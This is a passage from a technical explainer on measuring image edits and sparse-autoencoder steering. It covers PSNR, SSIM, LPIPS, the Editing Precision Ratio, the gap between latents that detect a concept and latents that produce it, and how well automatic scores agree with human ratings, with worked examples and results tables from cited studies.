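A higher PSNR is better. Although each image's PSNR depends only on its MSE, average PSNR and average MSE can rank methods differently. Suppose method A has an MSE of 0.001 on one image and 0.019 on another, and method B has 0.009 on both. Method B has the lower average MSE (0.009 against 0.010), but method A has the higher average PSNR (23.6 against 20.5), because PSNR is logarithmic and the very low error on A's first image raises its average a lot.

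In one of Jiang and colleagues' comparisons, their method had a better average PSNR than its main competitor but was slightly worse on MSE, SSIM and LPIPS. Someone who reported only PSNR would have concluded that the new method preserved the background better.

SSIM compares small windows of the two images, x and y. It uses their average brightness μ, their variance σ² and the covariance $\sigma_{xy}$ between them:

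$$\text{SSIM} = \frac{(2\mu_x\mu_y + C_1)(2\sigma_{xy} + C_2)}{(\mu_x^2 + \mu_y^2 + C_1)(\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2 + C_2)}$$

The small constants $C_1$ and $C_2$ prevent division by zero. Identical windows score 1, and the score falls when their light and dark areas no longer line up.

Both MSE and SSIM are sensitive to small movements. In an extreme case, moving a wall with black and white stripes, each one pixel wide, sideways by one pixel swaps black and white at every pixel. MSE then has its maximum value of 1 and SSIM is close to −1, although nobody would notice the difference. LPIPS is probably more tolerant because its responses cover larger areas, but it also compares fixed positions, so a large enough shift will still raise it.

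For generated images, these pixel measures are most useful for checking that the background is identical. An MSE of zero outside the mask means nothing there has changed, but a high MSE could mean that the wall moved slightly or that it became a different wall, so we still have to check which happened.

### Comparing embeddings and named attributes

Another approach is to compare embeddings of the images before and after the edit. A general image encoder is less affected by the exact position of each object, but it may also miss small changes. A specialised encoder can measure a single property that matters. For example, He and colleagues use ArcFace, a face-recognition network, to estimate whether an edited photograph still shows the same person.

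They also introduced the Editing Precision Ratio (EPR), which compares the change in the target attribute with the changes in other attributes. For each attribute, a classifier f gives a score to the original image $x_i$ and the edited image $x_i'$. With N pairs of images and L other attributes:

$$\Delta_{target} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \big|f_{target}(x_i') - f_{target}(x_i)\big|$$

$$\Delta_{other} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{j=1}^{L}\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \big|f_j(x_i') - f_j(x_i)\big|$$

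$$\text{EPR} = \frac{\Delta_{target}}{\Delta_{other} + \epsilon}$$

The tiny constant ε prevents division by zero. Suppose we add a smile to one face, and the classifier's score for "smiling" changes by 4. The scores for "young", "glasses" and "blond hair" change by 1.0, 0.2 and 0.3, an average of 0.5. The EPR is 4/0.5 = 8.

EPR can detect unwanted changes inside the edited region, which LPIPS-out can't. For our dress, we could include classifiers for sleeve length, fabric and pattern. But the score depends on which attributes we choose. If we added three attributes that never change, the average side effect in the example would fall from 0.5 to 0.25 and the EPR would double to 16, even though the image would be the same.

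The absolute values also discard the direction of the change, so removing a smile counts as much as adding one. A latent that made half the people smile and the other half frown could have an excellent EPR. To test a latent for "smiling", we would need to check that the score for smiling rises.

A ratio also doesn't show how large the changes are. An edit that changes the target score by 0.04 and the others by an average of 0.005 has an EPR of 8, the same as our successful smile. When He and colleagues edited "smiling" with a single latent, the changes in the target score and in the other scores both grew with the strength of the edit, while EPR stayed nearly constant. With several latents, EPR fell as the strength increased. He and colleagues take the nearly constant EPR as evidence that their single latent is specific to smiling, but it also means that we can't use EPR to check whether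 the smile is strong enough to see.

Their results for "blond hair", from 32 photographs of faces, show how much the measures can disagree:

| Method | EPR (higher is better) | LPIPS (lower is better) | ArcFace similarity (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction without an edit | 0.110 | 0.169 | 0.943 |
| SwiftEdit | 1.302 | 0.227 | 0.387 |
| Concept Sliders | 0.760 | 0.491 | 0.544 |
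| CASL | 1.386 | 0.221 | 0.686 |

SwiftEdit and Concept Sliders are two other editing methods. SwiftEdit had less than half the LPIPS of Concept Sliders and a better EPR, but it preserved the person's identity less well. This supports the concern that an image can score well on LPIPS even though the face has changed. CASL, He and colleagues' method, did best of the three on all three measures.

The first row shows why we need a baseline. He and colleagues edit real photographs, which the generator first has to reconstruct, and the reconstruction alters them before any edit. The reconstructions had an LPIPS of 0.169, so most of the 0.221 for CASL may come from reconstruction. They also had EPRs between 0.11 and 0.77, depending on the attribute. *D-Scope* avoids this problem because its source images are generated, and the same settings reproduce them exactly.

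### Combining both goals in one score

Jiang and colleagues also combine text similarity and preservation in a single score, CLIP-BPB. For each image, they multiply its similarity to the target text by a penalty that depends on the LPIPS of the background:

$$\text{score}_i = 100\,\cos(\text{image}_i, \text{text}_i)\; e^{-1.8\,d_i}$$

Here $d_i$ is the background LPIPS, computed with the SqueezeNet network instead of AlexNet. The average score covers the 556 of PIE-Bench's 700 cases that had usable backgrounds.

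A product like this can rank an untouched image above a successful edit. Suppose the source image has a cosine similarity of 0.20 to the target text. With no edit, the background LPIPS is zero and the score is 20. If an edit raises the similarity to 0.24 but has a background LPIPS of 0.12, its score is 24 × 0.81, or about 19. Using the gain in similarity instead of the similarity itself would fix this, because the untouched image would score zero.

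The coefficient of 1.8 determines how much background change a better match can offset. In our example, the edit scores better than the untouched image only if its background LPIPS is below 0.10. With a coefficient of 0.9, the limit would be 0.20. Jiang and colleagues chose 1.8 by comparing methods on PIE-Bench, then kept it fixed for a second benchmark. The second benchmark is therefore a fairer test of the combined score, but the coefficient still depends on a judgement about how much each goal matters.

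### Choosing the strength for a comparison

Both the wanted and the unwanted changes depend on the steering strength, so we have to decide which strength to report. Xu and colleagues choose the strength with the highest target gain and use LPIPS-out only to break ties. In their "red dress" example, doubling the strength from 0.15 to 0.30 nearly doubled LPIPS-out without increasing the gain, so 0.30 is not chosen under this rule. But if the gain had risen even slightly, 0.30 would have been chosen over 0.15 despite almost twice the unwanted change.

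The choice can also reverse a comparison between latents, as in these invented results for two latents that both respond to red. Target gains are in units of 0.001.

| Strength | Latent A: gain | Latent A: LPIPS-out | Latent B: gain | Latent B: LPIPS-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 12 | 0.03 | 6 | 0.04 |
| 0.2 | 20 | 0.06 | 14 | 0.10 |
| 0.4 | 24 | 0.12 | 26 | 0.20 |
| 0.8 | 25 | 0.24 | 34 | 0.32 |

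Latent A makes the dress red with little damage but soon stops improving. Latent B needs a stronger push, which changes the background more, but it eventually has a larger effect. We could compare them in several ways:

| Rule | Latent A | Latent B | Higher gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best strength for each latent | 25 | 34 | B |
| Best strength with LPIPS-out of at most 0.10 | 20 | 14 | A |
| Gain at an LPIPS-out of exactly 0.10 | 22.7 | 14 | A |
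| Gain at an LPIPS-out of exactly 0.24 | 25 | 28.7 | B |

The second rule sets a minimum level of preservation, like the 90% requirement in Xu and colleagues' style-removal experiment. It suits applications with a clear limit on acceptable damage. But the result depends on which strengths we test. Latent A scores only 20 because the next strength tested does slightly more damage than the limit allows. A strength of 0.3 would probably have given it a higher score.

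Comparing gains at equal distortion avoids this problem by estimating the values between tested strengths. If two neighbouring strengths have distortions $d_1$ and $d_2$ and gains $g_1$ and $g_2$, the estimated gain at a distortion d between them is:

$$g(d) = g_1 + \frac{d - d_1}{d_2 - d_1}\,(g_2 - g_1)$$

For latent A at an LPIPS-out of 0.10, this gives 20 + (0.04/0.06) × 4 = 22.7.

Yeung, Poduval and colleagues (2026), in *Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models*, used this approach to compare ways of training SAEs on the generator Stable Diffusion 1.5. Their own method, ReSAE, trains one SAE on the activations from a series of denoising steps, after removing what a linear prediction from the previous step can explain. They steered 296 source images towards target prompts at several strengths. They then averaged the gain in CLIP similarity and the LPIPS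 distance from the source image, and estimated the gain at LPIPS values of 0.15 and 0.25:

| Source of the steering direction | Gain at LPIPS 0.15 | Gain at LPIPS 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Separate SAE for each step, predictable part removed | 0.198 | 0.365 |
| Separate SAE for each step, original activations | 0.190 | 0.387 |
| ReSAE | 0.184 | 0.337 |
| No SAE | 0.139 | 0.319 |

The top two methods swap ranks between the two levels of distortion. However, the 95% intervals are wide (0.076 to 0.321 for the top score at the 0.15 level), and Yeung and colleagues conclude that this test doesn't separate the designs. They also compute each direction from the target picture and combine many latents, so the test can't show whether a single latent corresponds to a concept.

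Their LPIPS covers the whole image, so it includes the intended change. A method that turned the entire dress bright red would reach a distortion of 0.15 sooner than one that tinted it slightly, even if both left the background alone. Matching methods on LPIPS-out would be fairer for local edits. But even with equal averages, one method could change a few backgrounds drastically while another changed all of them slightly.

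A full curve of gain against LPIPS-out contains all of this information. The curves for our two latents cross at an LPIPS-out of about 0.19, with latent A better below that point and latent B better above it. Xu and colleagues could plot such curves without generating new images, because they already have pictures at ten strengths for each case.

If a benchmark needs a single number, its designers should choose the distortion level before seeing the results. For an editing tool, the right level depends on how much damage users will accept. For the claim that a latent corresponds to "red", results at low distortion matter more, because a latent that makes the dress red only after the room has changed may be adding much more than red.

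## Why can a latent detect a concept and fail to produce it?

Detection and production depend on different parts of an SAE. The encoder template determines when a latent is active, and the decoder direction determines what it adds to the internal state. Training requires only that the activations and directions together reconstruct the internal states in the training data. They can do this even if a latent's direction consists mostly of something other than the concept it detects.

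### A dog latent that adds grass

Suppose the internal state of each patch has only two numbers, one for dog and one for grass. Every dog in the training images stands on grass, so a dog patch is (1, 3) and a patch of plain grass is (0, 3). If the constant terms are zero and φ turns negative results into zero, two latents can reconstruct both kinds of patch perfectly:

| | Dog latent | Grass latent |
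|---|---|---|
| Encoder template | (3.16, 0) | (−3, 1) |
| Decoder direction | (0.32, 0.95) | (0, 1) |
| Activation on a dog on grass, (1, 3) | 3.16 | 0 |
| Activation on plain grass, (0, 3) | 0 | 3 |
| Activation on a dog indoors, (1, 0) | 3.16 | 0 |

The dog latent is active on every dog and on nothing else, so its F1 for "dog" is 1. It even detects the indoor dog, which never occurred in training. But its decoder direction contains three times as much grass as dog. Adding a vector of length 2 in this direction to a picture of an empty sofa adds 0.63 of dog and 1.90 of grass.

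A pure dog direction, (1, 0), would steer better, but a dog patch would then need two active latents instead of one. Training therefore favours the mixed direction, just as it favours absorption.

We can detect this problem by testing reconstruction on indoor dogs. The SAE reconstructs an indoor dog, (1, 0), as (1, 3), a dog on grass. If an SAE reconstructs a concept badly outside its usual surroundings, steering may add those surroundings too.

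Steering with encoder templates instead wouldn't reliably help. The grass latent's template is mostly negative dog, which keeps the latent from activating on dog patches but doesn't represent what grass looks like. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen describe the encoder as discriminative and the decoder as generative. They cite earlier brain-imaging work showing that the weights that pick out a signal need not resemble it.

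Even a pure dog direction might have no visible effect, because an SAE learns to reconstruct whatever information a layer contains, including information that later layers don't use.

### Input scores and output scores

In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) measured this asymmetry in the language model Gemma 2. They first multiplied a latent's decoder direction by the matrix that the model uses to turn its final internal state into words, to find the 20 tokens (words or parts of words) that the direction most directly promotes.

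The input score is the share of the latent's strongest activations that fall on one of these tokens. If they take the strongest activation in each of 100 sentences and 82 of them fall on listed tokens, the input score is 0.82. The output score measures how much steering promotes the listed tokens after the neutral opening "In my experience,":

$$S_{out} = P_{steered} - P_{original}, \qquad P = \Big(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\Big)\,p$$

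Here r and p are the rank and probability of the highest-ranked listed token, and |V| is the size of the vocabulary. If steering raises a token's probability from almost zero to 0.8 and makes it the top-ranked token, the output score is about 0.8.

One latent in an early layer was active on the word "primary", with an input score of 0.82 and an output score of 0.000005. Steering with it had no useful effect at lower strengths, and at very high strength the model repeated "school", as though continuing the phrase "primary school". A latent in a later layer had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and steering with it produced a fluent sentence about a girl's hair.

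Arad and colleagues sampled 100 latents per layer. Latents in the first half of the network tended to have high input scores but near-zero output scores, while those in the last third tended to have low input scores and high output scores. Few latents scored high on both, and some of those produced a word associated with the concept. For example, a "contact" latent made the model write "lenses", much as our dog latent adds grass.

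This pattern may be partly specific to language. The late layers of a language model prepare the next word, so a latent that produces "hair" might be active on the word before it, such as "her" in "her hair". A diffusion model revises every patch in place, so we shouldn't assume that its early layers detect concepts and its late layers produce them.

Selecting latents by output score improved steering. Generated texts contained an average of 0.5 to 0.6 listed tokens without selection, and 1.1 to 1.4 when Arad and colleagues kept only latents with output scores of at least 0.9. Keeping random sets of the same size brought no significant improvement. But the output score and this measure of success both use the list derived from the decoder direction, so a high output score doesn't show that the latent produces the concept its top-activating examples suggest.

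### Better detectors that steer no better

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) scores detection and steering separately for language models. For each of four layers in two Gemma 2 models, it tests 500 concepts taken from automatic descriptions of SAE latents. The detection score is the AUROC on labelled texts, including some that use a related word in a different sense.

For steering, another language model grades each response from 0 to 2 on whether it includes the concept, follows the instruction and is fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three grades, so a response that gets 0 on any of them scores 0 overall. The table shows averages over the four layers:

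| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| SAE latent chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent chosen using labelled texts | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear classifier | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Difference between average states | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |

Choosing the latent with labelled texts made detection much better but steering slightly worse. The linear classifier and the difference between averages detect concepts almost equally well, but the difference between averages steers more than twice as well, even though Wu and colleagues steer with both vectors in the same way. A classifier can rely on weights that cancel unrelated signals, as the grass latent's template does. ReFT-r1 trains a single vector for both tasks and does well at both, so the two abilities are compatible.

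Arad and colleagues repeated the SAE steering test on Gemma 2 9B, keeping only latents with an output score of at least 0.1. The average steering scores were 0.546 at layer 20 and 0.470 at layer 31. They claim a two- to threefold improvement by comparing these scores with the 0.191 and 0.140 that Wu and colleagues had reported for SAEs. But their own scores without the filter were 0.293 and 0.387, so filtering raised the scores by only 86% and 21%. Filtering also excluded concepts whose latents had low output scores, whereas the published scores for competing methods covered all the concepts.

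Jørgensen and Hansen obtained good steering by selecting for detection more strictly. They matched latents to the tags that users give to posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer forums, using a version of F1 that changes the weight of false alarms:

$$F_1^{c} = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + w\,FP + FN}, \qquad w = \frac{(1-\pi_0)\,\pi}{\pi_0\,(1-\pi)}$$

Here π is the share of posts with the tag, and they set π₀ to 0.001. For a tag on 1% of posts, w is about 10, so each false alarm counts as much as ten missed posts. After excluding latents with very low output scores, they kept the 50 best latent-tag pairs for each forum.

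On several forums, the selected latents steered about as well as LoRA, a common form of fine-tuning, did in AxBench, but less well than prompting. Removing the output-score filter made little difference. A latent that passes a strict detection test may therefore be more likely to produce its concept too. But the experiment kept only the best pairs, so it selected concepts that the dictionary already represented well. Prompting also scored higher on these tags than on the AxBench concepts, so the tags were probably easier.

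### Locating an object and removing it

Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues (2026), in *Look But Don't Touch with Sparse Autoencoders for Unlearning in Diffusion Models*, found a similar gap in image generators. They used four kinds of SAE to try to remove objects such as horses and birds from generated images. SAeUron, SAEmnesia and G-SAE were for a version of Stable Diffusion 1.5, and the fourth was for SDXL Turbo. SAEmnesia and G-SAE use labels in training to tie concepts to particular latents.

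Methods for removing an object usually push the internal state against the directions of the object's latents. SAeUron and SAEmnesia rescale high activations much as Xu and colleagues did to remove styles, but they replace the minus sign with an adjustable negative multiplier. With a multiplier of −5, an activation of 3 on a latent that averages 2 becomes −5 × 2 × 3 = −30, although these latents are never negative in normal use. G-SAE and the SDXL Turbo SAE instead subtract a multiple of the decoder direction on patches where the object's latents are active.

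Cassano and colleagues compared steering with a method that uses the latents only as detectors. They marked every patch where at least one of the object's latents exceeded its average activation, then widened the marked area by one patch. They then replaced the internal state of each marked patch with that of a random unmarked patch in the same image. Both methods use the same latents to find the object, but only steering uses their decoder directions.

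The artifact rate is the percentage of images in which a vision-language model detected visible damage. The removal rate is the percentage in which a classifier no longer recognised the object.

| SAE | Artifact rate, steering | Artifact rate, replacement | Removal rate, steering | Removal rate, replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAeUron | 57.0 | 16.3 | 87.2 | 85.4 |
| SAEmnesia | 49.8 | 15.5 | 94.7 | 91.4 |
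| G-SAE | 43.1 | 22.5 | 78.1 | 94.0 |
| SDXL Turbo SAE | 61.0 | 8.0 | 13.9 | 14.4 |

With no removal, the artifact rate was 2% for Stable Diffusion and 1% for SDXL Turbo. For SAeUron, replacement removed objects almost as often as steering and caused much less damage. Steering's removal rate may also be overstated, because a classifier can fail to recognise a horse in a ruined image. The SDXL Turbo result is weaker evidence for replacement, since both methods removed the object in at most about one image in seven.

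In a smaller check with 18 people, they found artifacts in 90.7% of the SAEmnesia images with steering and 10.0% with replacement.

Cassano and colleagues attribute the damage to steering producing internal states that don't normally occur in the generator. With the median multiplier, 27.6% of the individual values in SAeUron's steered states fell outside their original range, compared with 28%, 18.8% and 83.7% for the other SAEs. Most unsteered states had a length of around 100, while some steered ones reached 1,000. Replacement avoids much of this problem because every state it inserts comes from the same image at the same denoising step.

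The latents were useful but imperfect detectors. Without the extra one-patch border, the removal rate with SAeUron's latents fell from 85.4% to 49.1%. Results also varied between objects. Replacement lowered SAeUron's artifact rate from 98.0% to 3.9% for birds, but only from 56.9% to 52.9% for dogs, and not at all for humans.

These experiments remove a concept, so they don't directly test whether a latent can produce one. A large push against a direction that does represent "horse" could also damage an image, so an equally large push in a random direction would again be a useful control.

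### Production in models that output no images

A vision encoder such as CLIP turns an image into a vector, so steering it doesn't produce a picture. However, we can change a latent and see how this affects CLIP's match between the image and a list of words. Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, set one latent to a high value on all patches and measured the change in the probability of each word. If $P_v$ and $\tilde{P}_v$ are the probabilities of word v before and after steering, the score for a latent is in essence:

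$$S = \sum_{v} (\tilde{P}_v - P_v)^2$$

They average this over images. If steering moves nearly all the probability to "dragon" from thousands of words that each had very little, S is close to 1. If it spreads the probability evenly over four words, S is about 4 × 0.25² = 0.25.

At one late layer, 1,322 of the 12,000 latents tested scored above 0.10, and about 100 put nearly all the probability on one word. In a comparison covering a quarter of that layer's latents and neurons, steering with latents could strongly promote about 550 of 5,000 words, versus about 50 with CLIP's own neurons.

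S measures how concentrated the effect is, but not whether the effect matches what the latent detects. A latent that is active on dogs and promotes "dragon" could have a perfect score. To test whether a latent produces a named concept, we should choose the expected word from the latent's example images before steering, then measure how much that word's probability rises.

We can also connect the vision encoder to a language model and read the text that model produces. In *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, Pach and colleagues did this with LLaVA, which answers questions about images using CLIP's internal states. They gave it a white image and asked for a short love poem. As they increased a "pencil" latent, the poem began to mention attributes of pencils and eventually was only about pencils. When they lowered a "knife" latent, LLaVA's description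 of a photograph of knives and strawberries left out the knives but still mentioned the strawberries.

They also asked LLaVA to describe an image in one word, before and after setting a latent to 100. They then measured the CLIP similarity between the word and the latent's 16 top-activating images:

| Input | Before steering | After steering |
|---|---|---|
| White image, 1,000 latents | 0.212 | 0.259 |
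| 1,000 photographs, 10 latents | 0.211 | 0.263 |

For comparison, randomly paired images and class names had an average similarity of 0.185, and correctly paired ones had 0.283. Steering moved the score by about half the difference between these two averages. Pach and colleagues report a 22% improvement, which is relative to the score before steering.

This test is closer to what we need because it compares the effect with the latent's own examples. Its main limitation is that Pach and colleagues used the first 1,000 latents of a Matryoshka SAE. These all belong to the first nested group and tend to be broader than later ones, so the results may not apply to narrow latents.

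You can also pass the steered CLIP vector to UnCLIP, which generates images from such vectors. In *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), ordinary SAE latents tended to produce noisier images than latents from a modified SAE, but this comparison is based on selected examples.

### Four combinations of results

Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, rank claims about a feature by strength. Reading a concept from a model's internal state supports only a weak claim. Stronger claims require an intervention and a measured change in the model's behaviour. For a supposed dog latent, the two kinds of test allow these claims:

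| Detects dogs | Produces dogs | What we can claim |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The latent tracks dogs, and its direction makes the model produce them |
| Yes | No | The latent is a dog detector, and we can use it to find or mask dogs |
| No | Yes | The direction is useful for adding dogs, but the latent's activation doesn't tell us whether a dog is present |
| No | No | These tests don't support calling it a dog latent |

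We should test detection on images that separate dogs from their surroundings, such as the edited pairs used for TAPAScore. We should test production in scenes where dogs are unusual, so that we can notice if the latent also adds grass. Even if a latent can both detect and produce dogs, the model might normally draw them some other way.

If both tests fail, the model may still represent dogs, for example because the SAE has split the concept among several latents.

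### When the intervention may be at fault

Steering may fail because the intervention was poor, even when the latent does correspond to the concept. The strength may be too low to have an effect or so high that it damages the image. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) measured how strongly language-model latents had to be steered before they responded. At one layer of a 9-billion-parameter model, 2.7% of latents did not respond within the tested range, compared with 46% at a deeper layer. The study had already excluded latents that had almost no effect on the output at a fixed reference strength, so many of these failures were probably due to the limited range tested rather than to useless latents.

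Joseph and colleagues suggest other reasons why steering a latent might not have a clear effect. The latent may need other latents to be active at the same time, or their word list may lack a name for what the latent produces.

A poor intervention is a plausible explanation for the results of Cassano and colleagues, whose steered states were often far outside the normal range. Xu and colleagues found that smaller pushes with single latents could, on average, move images towards a target. But a poor intervention doesn't easily explain the AxBench results. Wu and colleagues added different vectors at the same layers and tuned the strength for each method, yet vectors that detected concepts equally well had very different steering scores.

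We can test the reply by steering with a reference direction at the same layer, on the same patches and over the same range of strengths. One suitable reference is the difference between average internal states with and without dogs, as in Oracle Dense. If the reference produces dogs and the latent doesn't, the problem is probably the latent's direction. If neither produces dogs, we can copy the complete internal states of dog patches into the new image. If a dog then appears, the layer can carry the necessary information, so the problem is probably the steering method. If none appears, that layer may be the wrong place to intervene.

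As with steering strength, a setting that works needs a second test on new images. Until a latent passes that test, nobody has shown that it produces dogs, though it may still be able to.

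## Do people agree with the scores given to edited images?

Neural networks produce both of the main steering scores, target gain and LPIPS-out. A target gain of 0.029 means that SigLIP 2 places the edited dress closer to "red dress", but a person comparing the two pictures may see no difference, or a ruined dress. We therefore need to compare the scores with people's judgments. Nearly all the evidence comes from ordinary image editing, in which a model changes a picture according to a written instruction.

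### What to ask people

We can ask people whether the requested change happened, whether everything else stayed the same, whether the picture looks right, or which of two edits is better. The same picture can score well on some of these questions and badly on others.

In *Evaluating Image Editing with LLMs* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2026), 20 people rated 5,120 edits by ten editing models. Each person saw the source image, the edited image and the prompt, and gave separate ratings from 1 to 5 for visual quality, following the instruction and preservation. One model, CDS, scored well on preservation but less well on following the instruction, apparently because it changed very little.

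A single overall rating can hide a failure to follow the instruction. Gao and colleagues average the scores for quality, preservation and following the instruction. If a model returns the source photograph unchanged and gets 5, 5 and 1, its average is 3.7. A successful edit with slight damage might get 4, 3 and 4, which also averages 3.7. In a test of a "red" latent, a latent with no effect could therefore get a respectable overall rating.

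Some people are also stricter than others. If a person's ratings have an average of μ and a standard deviation of σ, Gao and colleagues convert each rating m to

$$z' = \frac{100\,(z + 3)}{6}, \qquad z = \frac{m - \mu}{\sigma}$$

and then average z′ over the raters. With σ = 1, a 4 becomes 67 if the person's average is 3, but only 50 if it is 4.

### Rank correlation and pairwise agreement

Once we have human ratings, we need to measure how well a score matches them. Spearman's rank correlation compares two rankings of the same m images. If $d_i$ is the difference between the two ranks of image i:

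$$\rho_S = 1 - \frac{6 \sum_i d_i^2}{m(m^2 - 1)}$$

Suppose people rank four edits 1, 2, 3, 4, and ranking them by score gives 2, 1, 4, 3. Every rank is off by one, so the squared differences add up to 4 and the Spearman correlation is 1 − 24/60 = 0.6.

Pairwise agreement is the share of pairs that people and the score put in the same order. Four edits form six pairs. The score reverses the first two edits and the last two but orders the other four pairs as people do, so the agreement is 4/6, or 67%. A score unrelated to human judgement has a correlation of about 0 but a pairwise agreement of about 50%.

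Even a perfect score would not agree with human ratings 100% of the time, because those ratings are noisy. *Balancing Preservation and Modification* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports a variance of 1.06 between the three people who rated each edit on a five-point scale. If these differences are random, the gap between two three-person averages has a standard error of √(2 × 1.06/3) = 0.84. Raters would then put two edits that truly differ by half a point in the right order only about 72% of the time. The real limit is probably higher, because some raters are stricter than others, and that part of the variance cancels out when the same people rate both edits.

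### The human judgements behind LPIPS and DreamSim

LPIPS's weights are fitted to human judgements, but the people who made them had a much simpler task than judging an edited scene. In 2018, Zhang, Isola and colleagues showed them a patch of 64 by 64 pixels and two distorted versions of it, and asked which version was closer to the original. The distortions included noise, blur, compression and the errors of image-processing networks.

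A patch of that size covers about 0.4% of a picture 1,024 pixels wide and high. The experiment did not ask anyone to look at a whole room and judge whether it was still the same room. Adding fine grain to the entire background may well produce a higher LPIPS than replacing a painting on the wall, but most people would say that only the first edit preserved the scene.

DreamSim, from 2023, is closer to what we need. Its developers showed people three whole generated pictures at a time and asked which of two was more like the third. The pictures differed in pose, layout and colour, for example. But DreamSim compares whole images, so to measure only the background we would first have to hide the dress in both pictures. Neither Li and colleagues nor Gao and colleagues tested DreamSim, so their results don't show whether it matches human judgements of edits better than LPIPS does.

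### A score that separates the object from its surroundings

Li and colleagues wanted a score that treats the edited object and its surroundings differently. For the instruction "replace the clock with a street sign", their score, BPM, works like this:

1. A language model names the object before and after the edit ("clock" and "street sign"), and decides whether its size or position should change.
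2. Detection and segmentation models outline the clock in the source image and the sign in the edited one.
3. Simple rules check whether the size and position are as expected, and give 0 or 1 for each.
4. CLIP measures whether the object changed in the direction that the words describe.
5. The pixel distance outside both outlines measures preservation.

For the fourth step, let $C_0$ and $C_1$ be the crops around the object before and after the edit, and $q_0$ and $q_1$ its two names. With $E_V$ and $E_T$ for CLIP's image and text encoders, the score is:

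$$S_{modify} = \cos\big(E_V(C_1) - E_V(C_0),\; E_T(q_1) - E_T(q_0)\big)$$

This directional similarity uses the same idea as contrastive retrieval, because subtracting the clock should leave only the change.

The table shows how often each score agreed with people about which of two edits of the same image was better. Each figure is an average over six pairs of editing systems. For the first four scores, a smaller change from the source image counts as better.

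| Score | Local edits | Whole-image edits |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel distance from the source | 70% | 66% |
| LPIPS from the source | 68% | 69% |
| DINO similarity to the source | 67% | 67% |
| CLIP similarity to the source | 64% | 70% |
| CLIP similarity to the text | 45% | 82% |
| GPT-4o as a judge | 75% | 73% |
| BPM | 80% | 83% |

Similarity to the text was slightly worse than guessing on local edits, such as changing the colour of one object, but almost as good as BPM on edits that restyle the whole picture. Li and colleagues suggest that ignoring the source image matters less when most of the picture is supposed to change.

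A test on sets of three images confirmed this weakness. Each set contained a good edit, the source image with added noise, and a new picture generated from the instruction alone. Similarity to the text was highest for the new picture in 83% of cases and for the good edit in 13%. LPIPS always ranked the noisy source first, because it measures only how much has changed. BPM ranked the good edit first in 87% of cases.

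BPM's lead is less certain than it looks in the table. Li and colleagues chose how to weight its two main parts by comparing the results with human ratings of 100 edits. If those edits were also in the main test, the 80% is slightly too high. The comparisons of whole-image edits seem to cover only about 15 to 40 pairs each, far too few to distinguish 83% from 82%.

### Preservation scores do better than text similarity

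Li and colleagues also asked people to rate the change and the preservation separately. Separate ratings are more useful for steering because we can compare each one with the score meant to measure the same thing.

To measure the change, they tested CLIP's similarity between the target text and a crop of the edited object. This is the closest counterpart to the target gain in *D-Scope*. When two edits start from the same source image, the target gain subtracts the same number from both, so it ranks them in the same order as the crop's similarity. The crop's similarity agreed with people on 64%, 62%, 48% and 54% of pairs in four comparisons of editing systems, an average of 57%. Directional similarity averaged 63%. The study used only about 100 instructions, so each of these figures could easily be off by five percentage points.

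Simple pixel distance agreed with people about preservation on an average of 82% of pairs in three comparisons. Masking out the edited object raised this to only 83%, so in these data it hardly changed which edit scored better.

A specialised benchmark gives a similar picture. Liu, He and colleagues (2025) built MedEBench from 1,182 pairs of medical images taken before and after treatment, with instructions such as "remove wisdom teeth". Two experts ranked the results of several editing models on 260 tasks, and their rankings had a correlation of 0.91 with each other. The table shows the rank correlation between automatic scores and the experts' rankings:

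| Score | Requested change | Preservation | Visual quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP similarity to the instruction | 0.16 | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| LPIPS from the real "after" image | 0.38 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| SSIM with the real "after" image | 0.20 | 0.66 | 0.43 |
| SSIM with the source, outside the target | 0.21 | 0.82 | 0.45 |
| GPT-4o's rating of the change | 0.79 | 0.18 | 0.46 |
| GPT-4o's rating of preservation | 0.43 | 0.57 | 0.76 |
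| GPT-4o's rating of quality | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.82 |

Masked SSIM matched the experts' judgments of preservation well, but CLIP similarity was nearly useless for judging the requested change. We can't judge LPIPS-out from the LPIPS figure, because Liu and colleagues compared each edit with the real result of the treatment instead of the source image. We also can't tell how much of the improvement from ordinary to masked SSIM is due to the mask, because the reference image changed too.

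CLIP may do worse on medical images than on dresses, because medical images are less common among the captioned pictures it was trained on. But CLIP's scores also only weakly match the ratings by Gao and colleagues, which cover everyday photographs. The rank correlation with ratings of how well the edit followed the instruction was 0.14 for CLIPScore and 0.28 for ImageReward, a model trained on human preferences.

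We can't use their table for preservation because it contains errors. In the rows for PSNR, SSIM and similar measures, every value after the first three changes by a constant amount from one column to the next, apart from lost minus signs. Real correlations wouldn't change so evenly. For CLIPScore and ImageReward, the preservation values are identical to the quality values. In those two rows, the values for following the instruction have neither problem.

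### Why text similarity and people disagree

One common reason is that the intended change can appear on the wrong object. Suppose the prompt shows a woman in a green dress and a hat, and steering is meant to turn the dress red but turns the hat red instead. The picture now contains both red and a dress, so its similarity to "red dress" may rise. Cropping helps only if it removes the hat. We can test for this by comparing the picture with "a red hat and a green dress" and "a green hat and a red dress". If its similarity to the first phrase rises more, steering has probably coloured the wrong object.

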